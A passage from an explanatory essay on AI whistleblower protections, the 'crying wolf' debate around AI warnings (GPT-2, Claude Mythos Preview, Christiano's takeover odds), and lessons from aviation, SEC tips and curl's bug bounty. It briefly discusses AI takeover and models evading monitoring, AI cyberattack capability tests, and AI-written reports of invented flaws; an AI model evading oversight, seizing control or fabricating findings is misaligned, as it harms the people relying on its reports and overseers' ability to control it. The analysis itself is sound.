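Lawmakers have since tried to fill this gap. California's SB 53, a law on the safety of the most advanced AI models, has been in force since 1 January 2026. The EU's AI Act extended the bloc's general whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act from 2 August 2026. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in the US Congress in May 2025 with bipartisan support, but as of December 2026 it has not passed. Unless it passes before the new Congress meets in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

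| | Who is covered | What they must believe | Whom they can tell | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Reasonable cause to believe there is a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law | State attorney general, federal authorities, a superior, or a covered colleague who can investigate or fix the problem | Lawsuit, temporary court orders and lawyers' fees |
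| EU directive | Workers, contractors, applicants and former staff, among others | Reasonable grounds to believe the information was true when they reported it and concerned a breach | Internal channels and authorities; the public in limited cases | Compensation and interim relief under national law |
| US federal bill | Current and former employees and contractors | Reasonable belief in a breach of federal law, a security lapse that could let someone steal the technology, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, or a superior or investigator at the company | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages |

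All three require the person's belief to have been reasonable, not correct, which is a form of process accountability. The EU directive is the most explicit. Its preamble preserves protection for someone who reports inaccurate information by honest mistake, and the directive also requires member states to penalise people who knowingly report false information.

SB 53 has the narrowest coverage. It protects an employee who tests a model for dangerous abilities, but probably not a programmer who notices the same abilities by chance. The danger must also be a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The risk must involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

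The text does not define how probable the harm has to be. A 5% chance of a thousand deaths is a good reason to warn, but a judge would have to decide whether it is a "specific and substantial danger". Lawyers for a lab could argue that something with a 95% chance of not happening is neither specific nor substantial. This matters most to people with justified warnings about unlikely events, who won't know the answer until somebody brings a case.

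The EU whistleblower directive covers reports of breaches of the AI Act, but a dangerous capability is not in itself a breach. Companies with the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks, so an engineer would have to connect her concern to a failure to do so. The directive also works through each member state's law, so it may not protect someone in San Francisco. Many Google DeepMind researchers work in London, outside both California and the EU. They depend on an older British law that protects people who report a reasonable belief that someone's health or safety is likely to be in danger.

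The federal bill would protect the engineer most, since it covers every employee and does not require a breach of the law. But unless she reports a breach or a security lapse, its wording concerns a *failure to respond* to a danger. It may therefore not cover an employee who reports a danger on the day she finds it, because her company has not yet failed to respond.

None of the three lists groups such as METR as a recipient, although the 2024 signatories had asked to be able to report to an independent organisation with relevant expertise. SB 53 would therefore probably not have protected messages to METR or Greenblatt, even if they had contained a warning and nothing secret. It could protect anything Korbak, Wang or Balesni had told their managers about a catastrophic risk. If one of them sued and showed that such a report had contributed to the dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove by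 clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed that person anyway for legitimate reasons, which would test its account much more rigorously than an exchange of statements on social media.

### What the labs promise

SB 53 also requires large AI developers to let covered staff report these dangers anonymously inside the company. The company must give the person who made the report monthly updates on the inquiry, and must inform its officers and directors of reports every quarter. To use this channel, an employee need only believe in good faith that the danger exists, a lower standard than reasonable cause. The three labs' published policies go further in some respects.

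OpenAI published a Raising Concerns Policy in 2024, after the disputes of that spring. It gives staff several people to approach, as well as the anonymous hotline. It also prohibits retaliation for good-faith reports and confirms that staff may go to government agencies. The policy covers all kinds of concerns, so a safety researcher can use it without first deciding whether the problem is catastrophic.

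Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, included protections for staff who raise concerns in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out what the company must do before it trains or releases more powerful models. Under the October 2024 version, staff could anonymously report possible breaches of the policy to the executive in charge of it, and complaints about that executive could go to the board. Anthropic also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns in public, which goes beyond SB 53, because that law does not protect public statements. But the reporting channel was for breaches of the policy, and a model can be dangerous even if everyone has followed it.

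Google DeepMind's staff come under Google's general code of conduct. In it, Google tells employees to speak up about things they think are wrong and prohibits retaliation against anyone who reports a possible breach of the code, company policy or the law. The code covers all employees, from chip designers to advertising staff, and has little guidance on what to do with an uncertain warning about a model.

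All these promises have the same weakness, which is that the company that made them also decides whether a report was in good faith and whether a later dismissal had some other cause. OpenAI's policy was in place when it dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni, and the two sides disagree about why they were dismissed.

### An engineer whose tests find nothing

Suppose an engineer in San Francisco tests whether AI models will help people make biological weapons. In three of 200 test conversations, a new model gives what looks like expert advice on making a virus more infectious. She thinks there is a 10% chance that the model could help someone kill thousands of people. She saves the conversations, writes down her estimate and tells her manager, who delays the release by two weeks. Specialists examine the three answers and find mistakes that would have made the advice useless. Further tests find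 nothing worse.

Her alarm was false, but SB 53 should still protect her. Her job is to test for this danger, she reported it to a superior, and expert help with biological weapons is one of the risks listed in the law. The saved conversations show why her belief was reasonable at the time. It remains unclear whether a 10% chance is enough. If the company dismissed her the following month for "poor judgement", she could sue, and the company would have to show convincingly that it would have dismissed her even if she had not made the report.

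Small changes to the story would weaken her position considerably. If she had sent the conversations to METR without permission, she would have gone outside the law's list of recipients and probably broken a confidentiality rule. A programmer outside the safety team who had found the same three answers would probably not be a covered employee. He could turn to the company's policy and an older California law that protects people who reasonably believe they are reporting a breach of the law, but the model's answers may not have broken any law. If she worked in Paris, she could be wrong about the capability and still be protected, provided she had reasonable grounds to think the company was breaching its duties under the AI Act.

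Someone would still have to judge her belief after learning that the model was harmless. Under a law based on what she believed at the time, a judge is supposed to ignore the outcome, but judges are prone to outcome bias too and may still be swayed by it. Her written estimate and saved conversations would help show what she believed then.

The law would also do little about lesser penalties. Her manager might stop asking her to review important releases, or her colleagues might joke about the two lost weeks. She would find it hard to prove that either was retaliation, and few people would sue over them. If the law removed half of the penalty for a false alarm, her threshold for warning would fall from 50% to 33%, but she had put the danger at 10%, so by that calculation she would still have said nothing.

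## Public warnings about AI and the charge of crying wolf

AI companies sometimes warn the public about their own products. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text-writing program trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. The company held back the full version in case people misused it, and critics of AI warnings have cited the episode ever since.

### GPT-2

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists four ways people might misuse language models: writing misleading news articles, impersonating others online, mass-producing abusive or fake social media posts, and mass-producing spam and phishing emails. OpenAI gave no probability or date for any of these. It released only a much smaller model, said it was "not sure" this was the right decision, and promised to discuss it again in six months. It also acknowledged that some other researchers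 could reproduce the full model.

OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2 did not use the words "too dangerous", but the next day The Independent attributed that view to the creators in *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators* (Cockburn, 2019). Seven years later, The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* still presented the phrase as OpenAI's declaration. A tentative warning had become a confident one in a day, much as Sencer's "strong possibility" of swine flu had become a million expected deaths within a week.

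Some researchers thought OpenAI was being sensible, and others called it a publicity stunt. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), a post on the website of the research group fast.ai, made a case for releasing the model, though its writer did not claim to know whether OpenAI should have done so.

OpenAI then released GPT-2 in stages. The first version was 8% of the full size and the second about a quarter, according to MIT Technology Review. When the full model came out in November 2019, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but admitted that it could not know of every threat. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that misuse was possible: they trained GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. In a Cornell University survey, people rated the credibility of the full model's writing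 at 6.91 out of 10, barely more than the 6.72 they gave a version half the size.

Delaying the full release of GPT-2 probably prevented little harm. Other groups had released larger language models since August, and those had not led to obvious misuse either. Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, said at the time that a staged release was not very useful for work that others could easily copy, though it might set a useful precedent. But the delay also did little harm, since researchers had smaller versions to study and waited only nine months for the full one, so even a small chance of serious misuse would have justified it.

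Whether the warning was a false alarm depends on how long one waits. The misuse OpenAI warned about in February 2019 did not appear that year, but people have since used far more capable models to write phishing emails and propaganda. In November 2019 OpenAI said that misuse would become more likely as the models' writing became more reliable. Few people remember this forecast, though it was better than the February one.

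### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not make a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access to 11 partner organisations, such as Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others, so they could fix their software before attackers had similar tools.

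This time outsiders could check some of the evidence. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. Developers had already fixed both flaws. For many unrepaired flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a document. Once a flaw is repaired, Anthropic can release the document, and anyone can confirm that it matches the hash and so existed in April.

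The UK government's AI Security Institute also tested the model. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a simulated attack on a company's network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. But the simulated network had no defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended system.

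In May Anthropic gave figures for open-source software, whose code anyone can read. The model had rated 6,202 of the flaws it found there as high or critical in severity. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, checked 1,752 of these and found that 91% were real and 62% deserved the rating.

Sceptics were not satisfied. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) reviewed Anthropic's public list almost five months after the launch. Anthropic had reported 26,153 findings, but the list showed only 202 as fixed and 245 as withdrawn. Of the flaws whose severity both Claude and the developers had rated, Claude rated 92% high or critical and the developers 51%. Garrity works for a company that sells information about security flaws, but anyone can check his count.

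The small number of repairs is weak evidence of whether the flaws were real, because people still had to check most of them and report them to developers. The inflated ratings are a fairer criticism, but even if only half of the 6,202 flaws were rated correctly, about 3,100 would be serious.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier called the project a "fantastic PR move" and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without giving them the details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. The institute's tests strongly suggest that Mythos is better at attacks as a whole, but carrying out an attack and finding a new flaw are different skills.

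*Behold Mythos!* reports that about two months after the warning, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and a public version with safeguards, Claude Fable 5. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, the AI critic Gary Marcus took this as proof of a trick, which he summed up as "Scare, hype, release," and said some of the same people had used it with GPT-2. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, two of Anthropic's founders, had put their names to OpenAI's 2019 announcement of GPT-2.

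Anthropic had said in April that it hoped to release models of this kind once it had better safeguards, so the release does not contradict the warning. The timing is more awkward, because on 22 May the company said that no developer, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent severe harm, and within weeks it released such a model. Anthropic may have improved its safeguards quickly or lowered its standard. If it had published in advance the tests that the safeguards had to pass, outsiders could have told which had happened.

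The evidence about Mythos was far better than the evidence about GPT-2, but it showed only what the model could do. The likelihood that attackers would cause severe damage with such a model was still a forecast, with no probability attached. If the repairs prevent the attacks, many people will remember April 2026 as another false alarm, as some remember Y2K.

### Eight warnings with dates

Paul Christiano, who runs the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, gave a lecture in Toronto on 9 November 2026, just after joining the board of the OpenAI Foundation. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his opening claim that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". Christiano used "takeover" to mean that AI systems with their own goals would decide what happens on Earth, and that people could no more stop them than one person could stop the US military.

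Paul Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He put it near 50% over three years if AI labs do not take steps to prevent it (EconoTimes, 2026, *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%*). In an interview introduced by Patel (2026, *Paul Christiano*), he also gave a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, an AI powerful enough to overthrow the government would exist within a year. His distinction between the power to take over and an actual takeover is helpful, because officials in 1976 and 2009 got into trouble by confusing the spread of a virus with its severity.

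Headlines again went further than the warning itself. Wells's subtitle was that AI "will probably kill most of us". In his opening statement, Christiano had called it "reasonably likely" that many people would die in a takeover, and he did not present a takeover as certain.

The table lists his forecasts beside some earlier ones. The clearest failure is a warning about jobs from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, who said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists.

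| Who and when | Claim | Stated probability | Deadline | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, 2016 | AI will read scans better than radiologists | "completely obvious" | Five years, perhaps ten | Failed at five years, when hospitals still relied on radiologists |
| OpenAI, February 2019 | People could use GPT-2 for fake news, impersonation, abuse and spam | None | None | No strong evidence of misuse by November 2019; people later misused better models |
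| Hinton, May 2023 | AI will become smarter than people | None | 5 to 20 years | Open until 2043 |
| AI Security Institute, November 2025 | AI's abilities in cyberattacks double every eight months | None | None | Too low: the institute changed it to 4.7 months by February 2026, and two models then beat that |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Abilities like those of Mythos will spread before long, perhaps to careless developers | None | "not be long" | Partly fulfilled: OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also beat the institute's trend; severe harm still open |
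| Balesni, September 2026 | AI could kill all humans | Above 10% | None | Open |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover | About 10% | November 2027 | Open |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover if labs take no steps to prevent it | Near 50% | November 2029 | Open |

These are well-known warnings picked to show different outcomes, so we can't use the share that failed to estimate how often AI warnings fail. A fair count would need a list of every warning from some period, compiled before anyone knew the results. The table also leaves out people who predicted that nothing would go wrong, and their record matters just as much to anyone deciding whom to believe.

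The only warnings with numerical probabilities are still unresolved, so nobody can yet say whether the people who gave them are well calibrated. If Christiano's 10% is right, there is a 90% chance that in November 2027 critics will be able to call his first forecast a false alarm. A quiet year should not change many minds, because someone who began by thinking his 10% and no risk at all equally likely should still give his figure a 47% chance of being right. Three quiet years would matter more, cutting the chance that his 50% was right from a half to a third.

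That last calculation applies only if the labs take no steps. If they do take steps and no takeover happens, he can say the steps averted it, while critics can say it was never coming. He could make the dispute easier to settle by listing now which steps would count. If a forecast of a takeover comes true, there may be nobody left who can credit the forecaster.

### Few failures, or few tests

People who worry about AI often reply to the charge of crying wolf that their critics cannot name many specific predictions that failed. Critics tend to cite the two best-known public statements of 2023, one asking labs to pause for six months and the other comparing the risk of extinction from AI to that from pandemics and nuclear war. Neither gave a date for a disaster. Critics also cite proposals to regulate models above a certain size, some of which look far too strict now that larger models have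 proved harmless. But a proposal to regulate models is not a prediction that they will cause a catastrophe, because a rule can be a precaution against something unlikely.

This is a good answer to careless critics, but it is less impressive as a record of success, since people who make few testable predictions will have few failures. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people warning that AI could kill everyone, has repeatedly declined to say when. He may be honest about not knowing, but a warning of disaster at some unknown time can never be proved wrong, and readers have no way to tell whether the person giving it is thoughtful or a crank.

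People who can't say when a disaster will happen can still say what they expect to see first. Someone who thinks AI will one day escape human control could predict how often models will evade monitoring in a particular test next year. Several such forecasts would show within a few years whether that person understands the technology, though they could be right about the tests and wrong about the catastrophe.

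Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, has argued that safety advocates should stop being so anxious to deny that they ever raised a false alarm. In her view, if they are asked whether they cried wolf about an early GPT model and answer that nobody did, they accept that even one false alarm would be shameful. People who see a real risk may then stay silent until they are nearly certain, to save their credibility for a later danger. Yet if a wolf would do a hundred times as much harm as answering a false alarm, it is worth tolerating as many as 99 false alarms for each attack prevented. Grace acknowledges that anybody could use this argument to excuse endless alarms, so she proposes collecting people's predictions and scoring them.

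Her arithmetic is the same as that behind the warning threshold for the engineer's lab, and it is correct for villagers who share the harm from both false alarms and wolves. But the person warning and the audience may differ in how much worse a missed danger is for them than a false alarm. If a wolf would harm the shepherd 100 times as much as a false alarm but his neighbours only ten times as much, he will want to shout when the chance of a wolf is 2%, and they will not want to come. The gap is large for AI, because a pause in development would cost the labs and their investors a great deal, while much of the harm from a disaster would fall on everybody else.

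The argument also works better when the response is a small burden, such as sheltering from a tornado. The public could bear hundreds of false alarms if each led only to another week of testing. But stopping AI development for a year might cost a trillion dollars, and nobody could do that 99 times. People who warn of AI catastrophe would therefore do well to say what they want done at each level of probability.

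### What the labs gain from alarm

Some critics make the more personal charge that labs frighten people for profit. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture" over Mythos, as Small (2026) reported in Entrepreneur. The term usually describes a regulator that has come to serve the industry it oversees. Sacks worries that a leading lab can use fear to obtain rules that suit it and that smaller companies would struggle to meet. Ingram, in *Anthropic's new Mythos model*, compares the company to a boy who cries wolf while selling shares in "Wolf Inc." He adds that the wolf does come in the fable, which people who tell it this way usually forget.

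A warning about a powerful model also advertises it. Sam Altman of OpenAI called Anthropic's presentation of Mythos "fear-based marketing", and Marcus notes that Anthropic's valuation rose sharply afterwards. Investors might have paid just as much for a model that could find thousands of flaws if Anthropic had announced it cheerfully, so the rise does not show that they were responding to the fear. Restricting the model was also costly, because Anthropic put off general sales of its best model and promised its partners and others up to $100 million of free use.

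A lab's motive for warning matters most when there is no other evidence. If a lab would call its model dangerous whether or not it was, its warning is not evidence of danger. The British tests and the flaws in OpenBSD are evidence regardless of what Anthropic hoped to gain. The developer Simon Willison, quoted by The Decoder, agreed that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to "build buzz", but expected that the caution was justified in this case.

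The charge also doesn't fit everyone who warns. Christiano told labs to stop improving their algorithms "right now", a step unlikely to help OpenAI outsell its rivals. The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed gained nothing obvious from speaking out.

### A risk report that said too little

In November 2026 METR reviewed a risk report that Anthropic had published in August and concluded that the company had understated how much AI was speeding up its own research. A lab that only wanted to alarm people would not play down this danger, since AI that helps to build better AI could leave people little time to notice a problem and fix it.

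METR, which had seen internal data, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. Five days later, Anthropic said in a filing for its stock market launch that it had reached its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

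An understated report is a partial miss, since readers hear of the danger but think it smaller than it is. Understatement can be accidental, because estimates of something that is speeding up tend to lag behind it. The AI Security Institute has no models to sell, and it still had to raise its estimate of progress in cyberattacks, as The Decoder reports. But a company preparing to sell shares also had reasons to sound reassuring, and outsiders cannot easily check which explanation is right. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers speed up.

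Critics who accuse labs of crying wolf rarely mention the labs' underestimates. If a company is accused of exaggerating each time it issues a warning, it has an incentive to choose the lower figure. A record of AI warnings should count underestimates as well as false alarms.

### Two labs that do not trust each other

*A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, examines the suspicion that a warning is a trick. It models two competing labs, each with a private system for detecting danger. Each lab decides whether to pay for a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

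The paper calls its first result a hysteresis trap. Hysteresis means that something stays in its old state after the conditions that caused that state have changed. In the model, each of the two labs sets its threshold for acting too high because it fears losing its place in the race, so even compelling warnings do not lead them to act together.

For the engineer's lab, the $10 million repair was worth making at a 1% chance of a $1 billion loss. If the repair also delayed the lab's next model, and a rival that carried on took $500 million of its business, the lab's threshold would rise to 51%. If both labs stopped for repairs together, neither would lose business to the other, and both thresholds would fall back to 1%. At a 20% risk, both would gain by stopping together, but neither would stop alone.

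To escape, one lab has to convince the other that the danger is real. The second result is that a lab can destroy trust by selecting evidence that makes the danger look worse. Suppose a test gives an alarming result for half of dangerous models and a tenth of safe ones. A rival that initially sees a 10% chance of danger should raise its estimate to 36% after an alarming result from one test chosen in advance. Now suppose the lab could have run ten independent tests and shown only the worst result. Even a safe model would produce at least one alarming result 65% of the time, so the rival should raise its estimate only to about 15%.

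If a rival cannot tell how many tests a lab ran, it will discount the evidence of an honest lab that ran only one test just as much. Exaggeration therefore does most harm when the danger is real, because good evidence then looks as if it came from a search for something frightening.

According to the paper, a warning is most credible when the rival could soon verify the evidence itself, because the lab then has little to gain from picking out its worst results. A lab that is far ahead may therefore be the first to find a danger but have the most trouble convincing others. An outside tester trusted by both sides might solve this problem, as the AI Security Institute partly did for Mythos, but only if it is allowed to publish its findings. The model is theoretical, so it shows how such a trap could arise, not whether Anthropic and OpenAI are in one.

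Even a warning that everybody believes can make a race between AI labs worse. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, assumes that the evidence of danger is fully verified. Publishing it helps defenders protect themselves, but also gives a rival information about the lab's progress, since dangerous abilities turn up more often in advanced models. The rival learns that speeding up is riskier, but may speed up anyway for fear of falling behind. Labs with the most valuable lead lose most if the rival speeds up, so they keep quiet more often.

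There is some evidence that labs react to such signals. Ding points out that OpenAI began work on the famous Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. OpenAI also expanded its programme for giving security experts special access soon after the Mythos announcement, but it had started the programme in February, and public records cannot show that the announcement prompted the expansion.

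Rewarding labs for warnings can backfire in this model. Suppose that 60% of the labs that find a danger are close to a breakthrough, and that a rival speeds up only if it thinks the chance that the reporting lab is close is at least 50%. If the rival speeds up, a lab close to a breakthrough loses two units and any other lab loses one. Preparing a report also takes between zero and five units from the lab. If a lab gains one unit from publishing, labs report 12% of the dangers they find and the rival speeds up after a quarter of the reports. If a lab gains two units, labs report 24% and the rival speeds up after half of the reports. Doubling the reward therefore doubles the number of warnings but makes the rival speed up four times as often. An observer who looked only at the published warnings would see more of them, from the same mix of labs, and might consider the reward a complete success.

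Ding finds that voluntary warnings reduce the overall risk, even though some rivals speed up, if a lab's only benefit from publishing is a lower risk of an accident that would hurt it too. The lab pays for the report and is harmed when rivals speed up, so it publishes only when the reduction in its own risk outweighs both. This result can fail if the lab also benefits from the warning in another way, such as through marketing. If Altman was right that Anthropic's warning doubled as marketing, the warning could have made an accident more likely even if it was entirely accurate.

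## Aviation reports, SEC tips and bug bounties

US aviation, US finance and the software industry have long had formal systems for collecting warnings. All of these systems receive far more reports than they can act on, so their operators have had to decide how to treat someone whose report is mistaken or unimportant.

### Telling NASA about a mistake

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same clearance in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United told its own pilots but had no way to tell pilots at other airlines.

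The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, wanted pilots to report incidents like United's. But the FAA also fines pilots and suspends their licences, and it recognised that they would not trust it to run the reporting system, according to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*. It therefore pays NASA to run the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which opened in April 1976.

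Suppose a pilot misreads a confusing chart and flies at the wrong altitude. She sends NASA a form, and two experienced aviation analysts read it within five working days. One of them may phone her for details. NASA then removes everything that could identify her, returns the part of the form with her name on it as a dated receipt, and destroys the original. If the chart looks dangerous, NASA alerts whoever can correct it, because it has no power to correct the chart itself. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* gives an example from 2023, in which the FAA responded to a notice and confirmed that two of its charts showed different directions for the same holding pattern.

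In its *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the FAA promises not to ask NASA for these reports or use them to punish anyone. The promise does not cover reports of crimes or accidents. NASA sends crime reports to the Justice Department and accident reports to the National Transportation Safety Board, and it sends the FAA copies of both, all with the names left in.

Filing also helps the pilot if the FAA learns of her mistake another way, such as from radar. The agency may still find that she broke a rule, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence if she filed within ten days and had no other violation in the past five years. The mistake must also have been inadvertent, and it must not have involved a crime or accident or shown that she was unqualified to fly.

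The FAA sets no penalty for a report that proves trivial, and NASA's advice to pilots is "When in Doubt, Fill it Out!" Pilots have followed that advice. NASA received 106,087 reports in 2023, and its *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) puts the usual number at more than 10,000 a month. In February 2026 NASA received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts, or about one for every 246 reports. A system that judged reporters by how often they prompted an alert would therefore count nearly all of them as failures, even though several reports may describe the same event and researchers use many reports to study problems such as fatigue.

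It is hard to say how much safer the reports have made flying. NASA says they contributed to the "sterile cockpit" rule of 1981, which bans unnecessary talk and tasks during critical parts of a flight. NASA also admits that the number of accidents prevented is "unknowable", as it usually is with averted events. Flying has become much safer since 1976, but aircraft, training and collision-warning equipment have improved too.

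The number of reports doesn't show how safe flying is, and SKYbrary's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* advises caution about statistics based on it. NASA received 107,879 reports in 2019 and 65,656 in 2020, presumably because the pandemic had grounded many aircraft, not because flying had become safer. The best evidence is therefore the individual corrections, such as those to the two charts. They show that some reports led to the removal of real hazards, but not how many crashes this prevented.

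### Abandoned landings

The pilot who misread the chart is reporting something that has already happened, so nobody can call her report a false alarm. Pilots face a decision more like the engineer's when a landing approach is unstable, for instance because the aircraft is too fast or too high. Airlines generally tell them to abandon the landing and "go around" for another attempt. Most unstable approaches would end in a safe landing anyway, so a go-around usually uses extra fuel and time without preventing an accident.

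Many airlines therefore have a no-fault rule, which promises not to discipline a pilot for going around. In the engineer's formula, this sets f, the penalty for a false alarm, to zero. If that penalty were the only thing stopping pilots, they would then go around whenever they saw any real danger in continuing.

In practice, pilots almost never abandon an unstable approach. Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017) found that about 4% of approaches were unstable and that pilots abandoned only about 3% of those. At those rates, 400 of every 10,000 approaches are unstable, and pilots abandon 12 of them. A paper for a regional safety group of ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, cites a study of 16 years of accidents in which aircraft ran off the runway, which found that a decision to go around could have prevented 83% of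 them.

These figures cover the whole industry, so they can't show whether pilots whose airlines have a no-fault rule do better than others. They do show that such rules have not solved the problem. A pilot who has landed safely from dozens of unstable approaches has learned that they nearly always end well, and a go-around still means a delay and an explanation to the passengers. Pilots who continue also face few consequences. The aviation news service AIN (2017) reported that the foundation's study criticised managers' oversight as well as pilots' decisions. If managers don't follow up landings from unstable approaches, the chance of being traced (v) is close to zero, and so is the expected penalty for taking the risk.

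### Tips to the SEC

Under a 2010 law, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, pays people whose information leads to a successful case with penalties of more than $1 million. The award is between 10% and 30% of what the SEC collects.

An accountant who thinks her employer is inflating its profits can send the SEC a tip. If the SEC uses the tip and wins a large enough case, it posts a notice and she can apply for an award. Officials recommend an amount or a refusal, and the commissioners make the final decision. Even a successful claim may bring no money. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) describes a whistleblower who explained complicated transactions, identified key witnesses and won an award, but was paid nothing because the SEC had not yet collected any money.

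The SEC received about 27,000 tips in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025. Two people sent about 12,000 of them, or 44%, and the same two had sent more than 14,000 the year before. In fiscal 2025 the SEC awarded more than $60 million to 48 people and refused awards to 275. In fiscal 2024 it awarded over $255 million to 47 people, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024).

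Excluding tips from the two prolific filers, the SEC made about one award for every 300 tips in 2025. This is only a rough guide to how many tips were useful, because cases take years and most awards were presumably for older tips. A tip can also help with a case but earn no award because the penalty is below $1 million.

The SEC can permanently bar anyone who makes three or more frivolous claims for an award, including claims on cases with no plausible connection to their tips. It barred five people in 2025. The rule applies to award claims, not tips, so it would not stop someone who sent thousands of useless tips but never claimed an award.

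The law also lets employees sue an employer that punishes them for reporting to the SEC, provided they reasonably believed that someone had broken securities law. An accountant who was honestly mistaken therefore has some protection, much as under the newer AI laws, but she gets no award. She also gets no award if she was right but the case was slightly too small. For awards of up to $5 million, the SEC normally pays the full 30%, so the same care in preparing a tip could earn her $330,000 from a case that brings in $1.1 million and nothing from one that brings in $900,000.

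One SEC rule does encourage people to speak before they are certain. It lets the agency reduce an award if the whistleblower waited unreasonably long, which the agency did eight times in 2025. The reduction works like a penalty for failing to warn, but it applies only to people who eventually report and turn out to be right.

### How AI changed the price of a bug report

Software companies and projects often offer bug bounties, which are payments to outsiders who find security flaws. One of the best-documented bounty programmes was for curl, a free program that a huge number of devices use to transfer data over the internet. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder, has published detailed figures.

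*From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025) describes how curl handles a security report. One of seven experienced developers usually replies within an hour. The team then spends between hours and several days checking the claim. It dismisses most reports quickly and moves bugs that don't affect security to a public list. If the flaw is real, the team and the reporter agree on how severe it is and work on a fix, and curl eventually publishes an account of the flaw.

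By October 2024 curl had received 477 bug-bounty reports and confirmed 73 of them, or 15.4% (Stenberg, 2024, *curl bug-bounty stats*). Rewards ranged from about $500 for a minor flaw to almost $5,000 for a serious one, and averaged about $1,220.

A bounty pays nothing for a wrong report, which discourages careless ones only if writing a report takes some effort. Let c be the cost of writing it, R the reward and q the chance that the developers confirm the flaw. A person who cares only about money should file when qR is greater than c, or

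q > c/R.

If a report takes a day's work worth $300, a researcher hoping for curl's average reward needs about a 25% chance of being right to break even. If an AI model can write one for $5, a 0.4% chance is enough. Someone could then profit from submitting hundreds of reports, nearly all of them wrong, while the developers spent hours on each.

Something like this happened to curl in 2025, when long, plausible AI-written reports of invented flaws began to overwhelm the team. The team ended the bounty at the end of January 2026. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* quotes the team's explanation that a bounty gives people "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems'".

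The number of reports fell substantially within weeks, as Stenberg (2026) noted in *curl security moves again*. But curl had also changed the website that people used for reporting, and it returned to the previous site in March, still without paying for reports. By April, reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate and the share confirmed had recovered to 15–16%, according to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). Stenberg attributes the better quality to a change in tooling rather than to the end of the bounty. When somebody asked him what had changed, he replied under his username, bagder, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed".

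Google's experience suggests that money may still matter. In October 2026 it temporarily stopped accepting reports of flaws in its products through its open-source bounty, after automated submissions, many of them invalid, rose sharply (Keverenge (2026), in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). That month Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, wrote that invented reports to curl had practically disappeared since the spring, although every recent report had involved AI. Google was paying for reports while curl was not, but the two also differ in many other ways and may not mean the same thing by "invalid".

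### Too many reports that are true

Better AI tools brought curl a new problem, a surge in reports that the team could not ignore because most described something real. In one week of October 2026, curl received about ten reports a day, compared with three or four a week a year earlier.

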